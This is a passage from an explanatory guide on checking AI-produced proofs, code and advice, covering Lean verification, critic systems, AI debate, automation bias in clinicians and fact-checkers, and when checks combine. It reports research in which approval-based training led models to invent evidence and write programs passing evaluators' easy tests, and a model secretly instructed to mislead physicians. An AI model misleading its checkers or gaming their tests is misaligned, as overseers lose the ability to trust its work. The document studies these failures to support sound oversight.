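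Hardware is a smaller concern. A memory fault could make one computer accept a bad step, but dozens of people produced the same exported file on their own machines, and several programs written in different languages then checked it. A random fault would be unlikely to produce the same wrong result each time.

Finally, most people have to trust whoever ran the checks. Both Sutherland and Rubinstein used Claude Code, an AI agent from the company whose model had found the proof. An agent could make a mistake or report a check it had not run. But Sutherland published the exported proof and the commands for checking it, so anyone with a large enough machine can repeat the checks without an AI agent. Con-leche needs about 50 gigabytes of memory, far less than Buzzard had for compiling the Fermat code.

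Even larger proofs may again become impractical to recheck. One Lean project already has more than 50 million lines, and de Moura warns that the current way of using external checkers will not scale to projects of this size. Independent checking would then depend on the few people with large enough machines, unless developers find a way to recheck only the changed parts.

### Software and its specifications

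A proof assistant can check claims about programs as well as about numbers. Someone first has to write a specification, a precise statement of what the program must do. For example, the specification for the program Con-leche is that it must never accept a proof of a false statement.

Computer checking is also useful for programs that read data from outside, because attackers can send them malformed input. The company Runtime Verification chose the part of Linux that reads descriptions sent by video devices. This code had contained two serious memory errors sixteen years apart, and attackers used the second to help unlock phones. The company set out to rewrite the code in Rust, show that the new version behaves like the old one, and prove that it is free of memory errors of this kind.

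Ten AI agents built a compression program called lean-zip and proved properties of it in Lean. One theorem states that if you compress any data smaller than a gigabyte and then decompress the result, you get the original back. This guarantee is useful, but a program that left every file unchanged would also satisfy it, so someone who wants smaller files has to test or specify the size reduction separately.

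*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an attempt to break lean-zip. An AI agent ran it more than 105 million times, mostly on automatically generated input, and found no memory errors in the program's own code. It did find two problems outside the proofs:

- Lean's runtime, the supporting software that every Lean program uses, could reserve too little memory for some data. The proofs had assumed that the runtime worked.
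- The part of lean-zip that opens archives trusted the file sizes written inside them. An archive of 156 bytes could claim to contain an enormous file, and the program would crash when it tried to reserve the memory. Nobody had proved anything about this part.

People could repair both problems and extend the proofs because they could say exactly what should have happened. Many tasks are harder to specify. Suppose a hospital asks an AI system to write a program that makes fair rotas for nurses. The hospital can specify that nobody works two shifts in a row, and a proof assistant can check that the program always obeys this rule, but "fair" has no such exact definition. The hospital might require everyone to work the same number of nights, but a program could meet that requirement and still give one nurse every Saturday night.

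## Using other AI systems to find errors

A proof assistant cannot decide whether a rota is fair, and people never translate most proofs, programs and reports into a formal language at all. The checker can still ask another AI system to look for mistakes. That system's opinion of the whole work may be no more reliable than the work itself, but a checker can often confirm a specific error without help. Here is an argument that 2 = 1:

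1. Let *a* and *b* be the same number, and not 0, so *a* = *b*.
2. Multiply both sides by *a*: *a*² = *ab*.
3. Subtract *b*² from both sides: *a*² − *b*² = *ab* − *b*².
4. Factor both sides: (*a* + *b*)(*a* − *b*) = *b*(*a* − *b*).
5. Cancel (*a* − *b*): *a* + *b* = *b*.
6. Since *a* = *b*, this means 2*b* = *b*, so 2 = 1.

Someone who last did algebra at school could read these steps several times without finding the mistake. If an AI system reports that step 5 divides by *a* − *b*, which is 0 because of step 1, the reader can confirm this from those two steps without knowing how to factor. If the system also objects to step 3, the reader can dismiss the objection, because step 3 subtracts the same amount from both sides, which is always allowed.

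An AI system that lists errors like this is called a critic. Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026) measured how much easier it is to judge a single alleged error than a whole proof in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*. They had gpt-oss-120b, a fairly weak model, judge either whole research-level proofs or single alleged errors in them. The score was the probability that the model was more suspicious of a randomly chosen bad case than of a randomly chosen good one, so guessing would give 0.5. The model scored 0.68 on whole proofs and 0.90 on alleged errors. The difference is large, though the comparison isn't exact because some of the alleged errors may have been easy to dismiss.

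A checker can work through a critic's list alone, or have two AI systems argue about the work in front of a judge.

### OSVerify

A critic that objected to every line would find every mistake, but it would be useless. Nie and colleagues therefore built OSVerify, which uses separate steps to suggest errors and to confirm them:

1. A proposer looks for possible errors in the whole solution. It then splits the solution in two, splits each part again, and searches every piece. It always has the full solution available, because a piece can look wrong if its assumptions appear somewhere else.
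2. A validator receives one alleged error at a time and decides whether it is imaginary, minor, or serious enough to invalidate the solution. In the main tests, it judged each alleged error 16 times.
3. OSVerify rejects the solution if the validator calls any one error serious often enough.

The threshold for rejecting a solution depends on how many correct solutions the user is willing to wrongly reject. Nie and colleagues mostly allowed OSVerify to reject up to 5% of correct solutions. At that limit, it rejected 58% of the wrong proofs in a research-level set, compared with 36% when the same model voted 16 times on each whole proof. Extra training for the validator raised OSVerify's figure to 62%. On competition problems, voting caught 38% of the wrong solutions, OSVerify caught 70%, and OSVerify with the trained validator caught 90%.

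Nie and colleagues used weak models to simulate problems that are too hard for the system checking them. They also chose the cut-off points using the test solutions, so the results for both OSVerify and voting are probably somewhat better than they would be on new proofs.

Suppose an AI system writes 100 research-level proofs and ten are correct. At these rates, an expert who reads only the proofs that OSVerify passes will get nine or ten correct ones and about 38 wrong ones. With voting, the expert would get about 58 wrong ones, so OSVerify saves about 20 readings. But four out of five proofs that it passes are still wrong. A checker can use it to decide what to read, but shouldn't accept a proof just because it passed.

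### Errors in research papers

Nie and colleagues also ran OSVerify with stronger models on eleven OpenAI preprints, each claiming to solve a central problem in its field. According to Liu, the preprints' subjects included unit distances in the plane and Kakeya sets in four dimensions. In every paper, OSVerify found a nontrivial mistake that OpenAI's own models had missed, and human experts confirmed the mistakes. The main conclusions all held after revision, so a confirmed error in a proof doesn't necessarily mean the claim is false. The checker still has to find out what depends on the faulty step and whether the author can repair it.

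OSVerify also found an error in an early draft of *On The Manin Constant* (Chi, Liu and Nie, 2026) that twelve rounds of AI review had missed, and suggested fixes for the three places it affected. The paper proves a conjecture, open for more than 50 years, that a number associated with certain elliptic curves is always 1 or −1. Liu lists the earlier reviewers as Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, whereas OSVerify was running on the older GPT-5.6 Sol. OSVerify's success therefore seems to come from how it searches and not from a newer model.

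Liu describes a similar case with an AI-assisted proof of a 2022 conjecture by Joel Kamnitzer. GPT-6 Pro drafted the proof, OpenAI's coding agent Codex reviewed it, and OSVerify then found a major error. After GPT-6 Pro repaired the proof, three more reviews by ChatGPT and Codex found no errors, but OSVerify found another one that invalidated the proof.

Liu helped develop OSVerify and co-wrote the Manin paper. These cases show that OSVerify can find errors that other systems miss, but a few successes picked by its developers can't show how often it misses errors itself.

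### Narrowing a dispute to one step

A critic can be wrong, and the system that produced the work may have a good reply. In a debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers, and a person or a weaker AI system decides which answer is right. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed debate in 2018 as a way to supervise AI systems that are more capable than their judges.

A debate can reduce a long dispute to a single step. Suppose a charity made and received 1,024 payments last year. Two AI systems agree on the opening balance, but one says that the charity ended the year with £8,200 and the other says £7,900. The treasurer has no time to go through all the payments, and does this instead:

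1. Ask both systems for the balance after payment 512.
2. If their answers differ, they must disagree about something in the first half. If their answers match, they must disagree about something in the second half.
3. Ask for the balance in the middle of that half, and continue in the same way.

Each question halves the number of payments in dispute, so ten questions reduce 1,024 payments to one. The systems give the same balance before that payment and different balances after it, so the treasurer needs to look at only one receipt.

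A system that gives a false final balance can't hide the error by falsifying the earlier balances too. Its version starts from the correct opening balance and ends with a wrong one, so at least one payment in it must be wrong.

The receipt shows which system was wrong about that payment, but it doesn't prove that the other system's total is right. If both systems left out the same £50 donation in March, they would agree about that month, and the treasurer would never check it.

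### When nobody can find the flaw

The treasurer's method works because an honest system can calculate the balance at any point. In other disputes, an honest system may detect that an argument is wrong but be unable to locate the error.

Suppose an AI system claims that a 2,000-digit number is prime, although it is the product of two 1,000-digit primes. The system divides all the possible factors into 1,024 ranges and says that none of the ranges contains a factor. Its opponent knows this is false, because fast tests can show that a number isn't prime without finding its factors. But if the judge asks whether there is a factor in the first 512 ranges, the opponent can't answer without factoring the number, which is practically impossible.

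In this example the judge could run one of the fast tests, but many claims have no such test. False arguments like this one will win if the judge accepts every argument in which nobody can point to a flaw, but correct arguments will lose if the judge rejects an argument whenever the opponent insists that it must contain a flaw somewhere. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem, and it is the main theoretical objection to debate.

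*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) mentions prover-estimator debate, a solution proposed by Jonah Brown-Cohen and colleagues in 2025. One system breaks its argument into smaller claims, and the other estimates how likely each is to be true, so the second system doesn't have to know exactly which claim is false. The method's mathematical guarantee assumes, roughly, that small errors in the estimates don't change the conclusion, which may not hold for some real arguments.

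Christiano suggests that the checker can also send back a tangled argument and ask for one whose intermediate results people can test. However, some true claims may have no such argument.

### Do debates help human judges?

Theories of debate usually assume that the judge answers small questions correctly. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested how people actually judge debates, in five experiments with a total of 507 participants. The questions covered ten scientific and technological topics that most people know little about, such as mirror life, hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules.

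Each participant chose between a true statement and a false one and said how confident they were. In the debate experiments, they then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, each defending one statement in three short turns, and chose again. For comparison, another group went through a consultancy, in which a single AI system argued for one statement, possibly the false one, and the participant could ask it questions.

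| Method | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy, one judge | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate, one judge | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate, majority vote of a group | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| Debate, group vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

The improvements after debate are statistically significant, but the small drop after consultancy is not. Guessing would be right 50% of the time, so a single judge who had read a debate did only moderately better than chance. The debate group also started ten percentage points below the consultancy group, so it had more room to improve. After reading the arguments, the two groups were only nine points apart.

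Discussing the debate in groups after reading it didn't further improve the judges' accuracy, which was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it. Judges who rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100 after reading a debate were right 75% of the time, but only 28% of judges were that confident.

Carro and colleagues asked factual questions that didn't require judges to follow a long chain of reasoning. Their results therefore support using debate when a checker lacks background knowledge, but are weaker evidence that debate would help someone check a 166-page proof.

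### Do debates help AI judges?

People can't judge every debate, so developers would like weaker AI systems to judge some of them. Carro and colleagues tried this, with mixed results. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, which could be due to chance, and that of the small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. The stronger judges probably knew many of the answers already, so debate could add little.

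Elasky and colleagues studied when debate helps a weaker AI judge. One system solved a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle, a critic agreed or disagreed with the solution, and the judge decided whether the solution was correct. The baseline was again consultancy, in which the judge heard only from the system that had produced the solution.

With three of the five pairs of models, adding the critic improved the judge's score by 7 to 16 points, on a scale that gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect solutions. With the other two pairs it made no difference. Elasky and colleagues identify two conditions for the critic to help:

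- The critic has to be better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones.
- The judge has to check what the critic says instead of just summarising it.

With the three pairs that met these conditions, the judges approved fewer wrong solutions and rejected about as many correct ones as before. Five pairs are too few to establish a general rule, as Elasky and colleagues acknowledge, but the second condition is good advice for human checkers too. A checker can test a specific criticism, such as "this program fails for empty lists", but has nothing to try if the criticism is only "this program looks unreliable".

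A single critique provided almost all the benefit in these experiments. Letting the systems reply to each other made no measurable difference to the judge's score. A checker with limited time can therefore ask for one set of objections and spend the rest testing them.

### Showing the evidence but not the verdict

How much people benefit from an AI assistant depends on what it shows them. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) studied this at Google DeepMind in *Human-AI Complementarity*, asking people to judge whether sentences written by Google's AI model Gemini were accurate. An AI assistant searched the web, picked out quotations, explained its reasoning and gave a verdict. Different groups saw different parts of its work.

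The main comparison used 280 sentences that the assistant was unsure about. The assistant was right about only 60% of them, while people working without it were right 69.3% of the time. Showing people only the search results and quotations raised their accuracy to 73.3%. No other version of the assistant produced a significant improvement.

Jain and colleagues then separated the sentences the assistant had judged correctly from those it had got wrong. The quotations raised people's accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% where the assistant was right and did no harm where it was wrong, with accuracy at 64.0% with the quotations and 61.5% without. People who also saw the assistant's reasoning and verdict reached about 85% where it was right, but did significantly worse than people with no help where it was wrong. They relied on the assistant too much, which cancelled out most of the benefit.

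Another group saw two complete analyses, one arguing that the sentence was accurate and the other that it wasn't. This very short debate didn't make people rely too much on the assistant, but it didn't help them either.

Dividing up the work gave the best results. The assistant judged the sentences it was confident about, and people who had quotations judged the other 280. Together they got 91.3% of all 1,918 sentences right, compared with 87.7% for the assistant alone.

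In a later round, participants had become much better at checking facts by themselves, and the quotations no longer made a significant difference. Showing them everything, including the verdict and the assistant's confidence, made them less accurate than working alone. Help that suits a beginner may therefore be wrong for someone who has been doing the same task for months.

Looking for evidence doesn't always protect people from a wrong answer. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) told participants that an AI system was usually, but not always, correct. After researching online, the participants became more confident in the system's answers, even when those were wrong.

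### How an assistant can hide its own mistakes

Overall accuracy can hide the most important effect of an AI assistant, which is what happens when the assistant is wrong. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected 35,613 judgments from 416 people on 3,957 questions, such as whether an AI agent's plan was unsafe or whether an AI system was lying. Sampura Research led the study, with co-authors from institutions including Stanford and the UK AI Security Institute.

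In a study by Shi and colleagues, AI assistance seems to have made almost no difference to the accuracy of three-person committees, whose answer was the most common one among their members. Committees without help were right 62.5% of the time. Committees that saw up to three possible answers from the AI model Claude Sonnet, with a short reason for each, were right 61.7% of the time.

But on the questions that Sonnet itself got wrong, the committees' accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6%. Here is what that means for 1,000 typical questions:

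- Sonnet gets 347 questions wrong. Committees without help answer 127 of these correctly, but committees with help answer only 71 correctly, which is 56 fewer.
- Sonnet gets the other 653 right. On these, committees with help give about 48 more correct answers than committees without it.

The 48 extra correct answers nearly offset the 56 lost ones, so the total hardly changes. But the two groups are not equally useful for checking. A person checking Sonnet's answer helps most when that answer is wrong, because repeating a correct answer adds nothing for someone who already has it.

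Shi and colleagues had tried to prevent this by showing the possible answers in random order and hiding how confident Sonnet was. Even so, when Sonnet's preferred answer was wrong and one of the others was right, people seldom picked the right one. In two of the eight datasets, those who chose from the list picked it only 11% and 16% of the time.

Another kind of assistance, in which Gemini split each question into smaller ones, had a similar effect. Overall accuracy rose to 64.5%, but accuracy on the questions Gemini got wrong fell from 36.2% to 21.8%. Gemini was supposed to leave the uncertain parts to people, but in one dataset it answered 96% of the smaller questions itself, so people were mostly reviewing its work.

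Shi and colleagues don't claim to have shown that the assistance caused these drops, because other differences between the groups may have contributed. But Jain and colleagues found the same pattern when they showed people the assistant's reasoning and verdict. The pattern is an example of automation bias, which also affects people who check AI-made work without an assistant.

It might help if checkers wrote down their own judgment before seeing the AI's. Shi and colleagues suggest testing this, since people and AI systems made different mistakes. Someone who always knew whether to trust Sonnet or an unassisted committee would have been right 78.0% of the time, compared with 65.3% for Sonnet alone, but nobody has found a reliable way to know which to trust. Shi and colleagues tried automatic methods of choosing between the human and AI answers in 260 set-ups. On average, even the best method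 for each set-up did slightly worse than always using whichever of the two was more accurate overall.

### Why agreement between similar models is weak evidence

Twelve AI reviews found nothing wrong with the Manin draft. The reviewers tended to overlook the same things, so their agreement was much weaker evidence that the draft was correct than twelve independent reviews would have been.

Suppose twelve hikers tell you there is a bridge across the river, and they all got this from the same map. If the map is out of date, all twelve are wrong, and asking a thirteenth hiker with that map won't help. You would learn more from one person who walked along the river this morning.

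AI models can make the same errors because developers train them on much of the same text and by similar methods. Shi and colleagues measured how closely the errors of different judges match, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 means that they get exactly the same questions wrong. The figure was 0.60 for Sonnet and Gemini, but 0.41 for people and an AI model. A human opinion therefore added more new information than a second model's did, even though the people were no more accurate.

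*Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) tested AI judges on simulated patient records containing deliberate errors. Combining six judges raised their score for telling unsafe actions from correct ones only slightly, from 0.81 to 0.85, because they mostly made the same mistakes.

Asking the same model again adds even less. As Nie and colleagues collected more votes from one model on the same proofs, the share of wrong proofs it could reject soon stopped rising. Extra votes give a more precise estimate of how often the model objects to a proof, but they can't reveal a mistake that the model never notices.

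Letting copies of a model discuss their answers can make the answers worse. In experiments by Carro and colleagues, panels of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4 discussed a debate after reading it. Judges in the minority gave up a correct answer 16.5% of the time, but gave up a wrong one only 8.6% of the time. In panels that mixed different models, they gave up a correct answer 11.1% of the time and a wrong one 27.8% of the time, so discussion helped the correct answer spread. The judges in the mixed panels also had instructions to play people of different backgrounds, so the improvement may not come from the mix of models alone.

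*AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026) argues that the value of AI assistance depends partly on how much the AI's evidence overlaps with the person's own. If a checker and an AI system both rely on the same summary of a paper, their agreement is weak evidence that the summary is accurate.

Using models from different companies is a sensible precaution but may not be enough, since the twelve reviews of the Manin draft already used models from both Anthropic and OpenAI. Giving the systems different tasks probably helps more. The committee member could give one system the statement of a crucial lemma without its proof and ask for a counterexample. Another could test the lemma's formula on cases with known answers, and a third could look for errors in the written proof. A misleading sentence in the proof might then fool only the third system, because the other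 two don't receive the proof.

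## Avoiding undue trust in convincing work

A checker can restate the claim, map the argument and collect objections from several AI systems, and still accept a wrong step because the page reads well. Accepting wrong work is called false acceptance. It can happen even when the checker is careful and no second AI system gives bad advice.

### How wrong work comes to seem right

People tend to judge a text true when it is easy to read, as Naito (2026) notes in *Flow-by-Flow*. This habit makes some sense with human authors. A student who doesn't understand a proof usually writes a muddled one, so a teacher knows to check a muddled page closely. A language model can write just as smoothly when it is wrong, so the teacher loses that clue.

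A confident tone has a similar effect. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which listeners relied on how sure a witness sounded even when the testimony contradicted itself. Lack and colleagues are mainly worried about AI products that display a model's "reasoning". People may defer to the display because it looks like a person thinking, but the text may not record how the model reached its answer. They want to discourage people from asking models for such explanations. That seems too strong for work a checker can test, because a valid argument establishes its conclusion however the model found it. It would still be a mistake to treat the display as a sign that somebody has already checked the work.

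A run of correct work justifies some trust, but less than it seems to. Suppose a bookkeeper checks 400 invoices that an AI system sorted into tax categories and finds no mistakes. Statistically, the system could still be getting about 7 in every 1,000 wrong. And if all 400 came from British suppliers, they are poor evidence of how the system will handle its first invoice from Norway.

Checkers approve more work when they are hurried. Naito cites research finding that patent examiners whose promotions left them less time for each application searched less and granted more patents, and that those patents were less often valid. Some checkers also have something to lose by objecting. Bettelheim (2026), in *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy*, reports research suggesting that doctors who disagree with AI are at greater risk of losing a malpractice suit.

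The false feeling of having understood the work is the hardest problem to notice. Psychologists have found that people greatly overrate how well they could explain everyday devices such as a can opener or a sewing machine. Spinellis (2026), in *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard*, explains why this matters more when an AI system writes the code. A programmer who changes unfamiliar code by hand has to understand it first, or the change won't work, but a reviewer can approve an AI-made change that passes the automatic tests without understanding it, and nothing reveals the reviewer's lack of understanding.

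### Bainbridge's argument and automation bias

In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge published *Ironies of Automation*, an essay about people who supervise automatic industrial plants. Engineers automate the parts of a job that they know how to automate, and leave the operator to watch the machine and step in when it fails. But even a motivated operator can't keep paying attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which hardly anything happens. The failures occur in unfamiliar cases, and an operator who no longer does the work by hand is out of practice. The engineers installed the machine because it makes better decisions than the operator, yet they ask the operator to judge whether those decisions are right.

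A bookkeeper who checks 100 invoices a day from an AI system that gets one in 200 wrong has, on average, one mistake to find every two days. Naito notes that when errors are rare, reviewers check less and miss a larger share of them. Checking can therefore get worse as the system improves. For example, if a system makes 50 errors in 1,000 invoices and the checker catches 80% of them, 10 get through. If a better system makes 5 errors and a bored checker catches 40% of them, 3 get through. The office is still better off, but the checker is contributing much less than the manager probably thinks.

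Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it. Researchers first described it in aviation, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning. It produces two kinds of error, which *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care* calls commission (following wrong advice) and omission (failing to act because the machine gave no prompt). *Black Box Warning* gives an example of commission from a study of heart recordings that a computer had wrongly labelled as atrial fibrillation. Clinicians accepted the wrong label in a quarter of cases.

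According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, the clearest measurement of undue trust comes from an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms, each shown with a suggestion they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the product's credibility. Twelve of the next forty were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings with a right suggestion | Correct ratings with a wrong suggestion |
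|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the suggestion was right, the three groups of radiologists did almost equally well. Long experience helped only when the suggestion was wrong, and even then the most experienced radiologists misread more than half of the mammograms.

### Clinicians who received wrong AI advice

Those radiologists had no special training in using AI. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a test, run in Pakistan between June and August 2025, of 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course that included evaluating AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers inserted errors into the advice on three of the cases.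 The physicians given the altered advice put the right diagnosis first in 76.1% of all their cases, compared with 90.5% for the others. If the two groups did equally well on the three unaltered cases, accuracy on the altered ones was about 29 percentage points lower.

Using the advice was optional, and NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of the physicians did. The course clearly didn't fully protect them from undue trust, but because all of them had taken it, the trial can't show whether untrained physicians would have done worse.

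Beginners have less knowledge to help them spot a wrong explanation. Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, gave 111 medical students 25 exam questions with a correct AI explanation, a misleading one, or none. Solan (2026), in *Study*, reports that students got 21% right without an explanation, 23% with correct explanations, and 9% with misleading ones. Correct and misleading explanations raised the students' confidence by about the same amount. The questions were too hard for these students, since 21% is roughly what they would score by guessing if each question had five options. The result therefore applies best to checkers who know far too little to judge the work, which is common when the work is AI-generated.

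*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared lay people with doctors, using an AI model's real mistakes. The 623 lay participants judged whether moles were cancerous, and the model was right about ten of every twelve. When participants saw only the model's verdict and confidence, their accuracy rose by 8.6 points where the model was right and fell by 14.6 where it was wrong. When a language model also explained the verdict, the gain was 13.4 points and the loss 21.1. Adding the explanation still raised accuracy on average, because the model was usually right.

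The 153 primary care physicians in the same research had a harder task, naming skin diseases from photographs, and wrong explanations did not mislead them in this way. Xu's explanation, as Zewe reports in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, is that clinicians check the AI against a diagnosis they already have in mind, whereas lay people use the AI's explanation to form an opinion. That is plausible, but the physicians had little accuracy to lose, since their first choice was right only 11.5% of the time without AI.

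Other results show less benefit from experience. In *Subversion of clinical judgment by conversational artificial intelligence*, Barrit, Salvagno and colleagues (2026) had 225 physicians work on cases from their own field with an AI model that was secretly instructed to mislead them in some cases. They made the correct decision 25% of the time with the misleading model and 83% of the time with an honest one. Experience gave no clear protection, and most of those who made harmful decisions reported nothing unusual about the AI. A model instructed to mislead is a worst case, so ordinary mistakes should do less damage. *Factors Influencing the Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Medicine*, a review of earlier research, includes four studies that found experts followed AI advice less often than novices did, and seven that found no clear relationship between expertise and following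 AI advice.

Physicians can keep trusting a wrong AI judgment even as evidence against it builds up. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, showed 118 physicians a series of 60 invented patients, each with an AI label describing the patient as highly or only slightly sensitive to a drug. The physicians chose whether to give the drug, then saw whether the patient recovered. The drug had no effect, since 70% of patients recovered with or without it, so the correct effectiveness score was 0 out of 100. The physicians gave it 68 for the "highly sensitive" patients and 47 for the others.

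For example, a physician who treats 20 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients will see about 14 recover, which looks like success. About 7 of the 10 untreated patients recover too, but the physician will notice that the rates are equal only by comparing the two groups. Some deference to the AI was reasonable at first, because the disease and the drug were fictitious and nobody had described the AI as experimental, but it was less reasonable after 60 patients.

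### Training on human approval

The way developers train AI systems can unintentionally produce convincing mistakes. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and the developer adjusts the first model so that its answers get higher predicted ratings. If the raters overlook some kinds of error, the training rewards answers that contain them.

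In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested whether reinforcement learning from human feedback teaches models to mislead people without anybody intending it. They had people judge answers from small language models before and after this training. Thirty-five evaluators had three minutes to decide whether an answer about a long passage was correct. Ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge a program, which they could run.

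The training barely improved the share of correct answers, but evaluators approved more answers. They accepted 41.0% of the wrong answers about passages before the training and 65.1% afterwards. The share of wrong programs they accepted rose by 18.3 percentage points. On the passages, the trained model had learned to select or invent evidence for wrong answers. Its programs were harder to read and more often passed the evaluators' own tests while failing others.

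The training reward explains the program result. Evaluators in a pilot study had written only two or three easy tests per program, so Wen and colleagues imitated them by rewarding any program that passed the two easiest tests. This training did not reward getting the hard cases right. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). Few people can read that much within the three-minute limit, so the evaluators had to rely on the model's argument.

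These figures come from two small, older models and can't be applied to current systems. The trials by Teng, Xu and their colleagues have since confirmed that plausible wrong explanations mislead people, but they didn't compare models before and after training on approval, so they leave open how much of the problem such training causes today. Checkers can still learn from the programs that a wrong program is most likely to pass the obvious tests. Someone testing a program that sorts names should try an empty list and two people with the same name, as well as an ordinary list such as Adams, Brown and Clark.

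### Writing down your own answer first

An AI system has calculated that two coats of paint for a living room will take 19 litres. The owner may think that sounds about right unless they made a rough estimate before looking at the figure. The room is 5 metres by 4 and 2.5 metres high, so the walls cover 45 square metres. A litre covers about 10 square metres, so two coats need about 9 litres. An owner who has already written down 9 will ask where the other 10 litres come from.

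Xu and colleagues found that both lay people and physicians did worse on cases the AI got wrong if they saw its suggestion before making their own judgment. But answering first has a drawback when the AI is right. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues gave 70 clinicians an AI system that scored nearly 90% by itself. Clinicians using ordinary resources scored 75%, those who saw the AI's analysis first scored 85%, and those who answered first scored 82%. The difference between the two AI groups could be due to chance, but those who saw the AI's analysis first scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps. Among those who followed the instructions, answering first also took about a minute and a half longer per case.

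The two results are consistent because writing down their own answer makes people less likely to move towards the AI's, which helps when the AI is wrong and hurts when its answer is better than theirs. For a checker, whose job is to catch errors, the benefit usually outweighs the harm.

The checker should keep their written answer private from the AI, because a second opinion adds little if it repeats the first. Everett and colleagues' system received the clinician's three diagnoses before giving its own supposedly independent list, which contained all three in 48% of a sample of cases. When the system went first, the figure was 3%. The comparison is rough, because clinicians who had seen the AI's list may have deliberately added different diagnoses.

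Nobody can write their own version of a 166-page proof, but the committee member can do this for smaller pieces, for example by guessing what a lemma must assume before reading its statement.

### Seeing the evidence before the verdict

The main evidence for this method comes from Jain and colleagues, whose fact-checkers did best when they saw quotations and no verdict. A checker can imitate it by asking for the data and calculations in one file and the conclusions in another, and opening the conclusions last. However, people who don't see the verdict lose some of its benefit when it is right.

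The method is limited when the work is itself reasoning, as in a proof, because a reader can hide the summary but still has to read the proof. Then it helps to read a lemma's statement and try it on an example before reading the paragraph that presents it as obvious.

### Pausing and looking for reasons to reject

None of these trials tested an enforced pause, such as a rule that nobody may approve a document within an hour of opening it. The evidence for one is indirect. The patent examiners became more lenient when they had less time, and *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care* lists heavy workload and time pressure among the conditions that make automation bias more likely. A pause slows the work, and it is useless if the checker spends it reading email. It probably helps more if the checker has a task to do during it, such as closing the document and writing down what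 the last section established.

Looking for reasons to reject the work has also not been tested directly here. Everett and colleagues scored all their clinicians on the evidence they gave for and against each diagnosis, so the trial can't show whether listing that evidence helped. Vinas and colleagues' experiment suggests that the search has to be specific. Their physicians had all the contrary evidence they needed, and asking "How many patients recovered without the drug?" would have led them to it, while a general resolution to be careful might not have.

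Asking people to reflect on their trust in general terms has not worked well. In *Facilitating Trust Calibration in Artificial Intelligence–Driven Diagnostic Decision Support Systems*, a step meant to help physicians adjust their trust in an AI system did not improve their diagnoses, and they still overestimated the system's accuracy by about 30%.

A checker who looks for faults will also reject some correct work. *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* examined 499 cases in which a clinician's first diagnosis differed from the AI's. The clinicians' final diagnosis was right in 95.9% of the 395 cases where they accepted the AI's answer, but in only 31.7% of the 104 cases where they rejected it. In *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, examiners disregarded correct AI advice and made a wrong diagnosis in 16% of cases. A checker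 who suspects a fault should therefore run another test before rejecting the work.

### Warning signs

A checker can't feel automation bias directly, but can notice some of its effects.

- **You are surer than before, but have tested nothing.** In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, radiology residents reread mammograms after seeing an AI's output. Their confidence changed in 19.2% of readings and their classification in only 9.7%, and confidence rose far more often than it fell. Rereading alone may explain part of that, but it isn't new evidence either.
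- **You can't explain the last step with the page closed.** Following each sentence as you read it is much easier than knowing why the step works.
- **You are approving pages faster than you did an hour ago.** The work may have become easier. If it hasn't, you are probably tired.
- **You answer your own objections for the system.** "It must have had a reason" is a guess about the author, and the objection is still open.
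- **You count references without opening them.** Lack and colleagues report that fewer than 1% of people who see one of Google's AI summaries click through to a source. That hardly matters for a film's running time, but it does for a citation that carries a proof.
- **You can't say what a mistake would have looked like.** In that case, finding none is not much evidence. Go back to the last part you tested yourself, and decide what result would make you reject the next one before you read it.

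## Deciding when a result has been checked enough

Every check leaves some doubt, and the checker still has to decide whether to sign off on the result. The doubt left after several checks depends mostly on whether they tend to miss the same errors.

### How checks combine

Suppose an AI system has written 200 proofs and half of them are correct. A check passes 95% of correct proofs and 20% of wrong ones, so 95 correct and 20 wrong proofs pass. A proof that passes is therefore correct with probability 95/115, or 83%.

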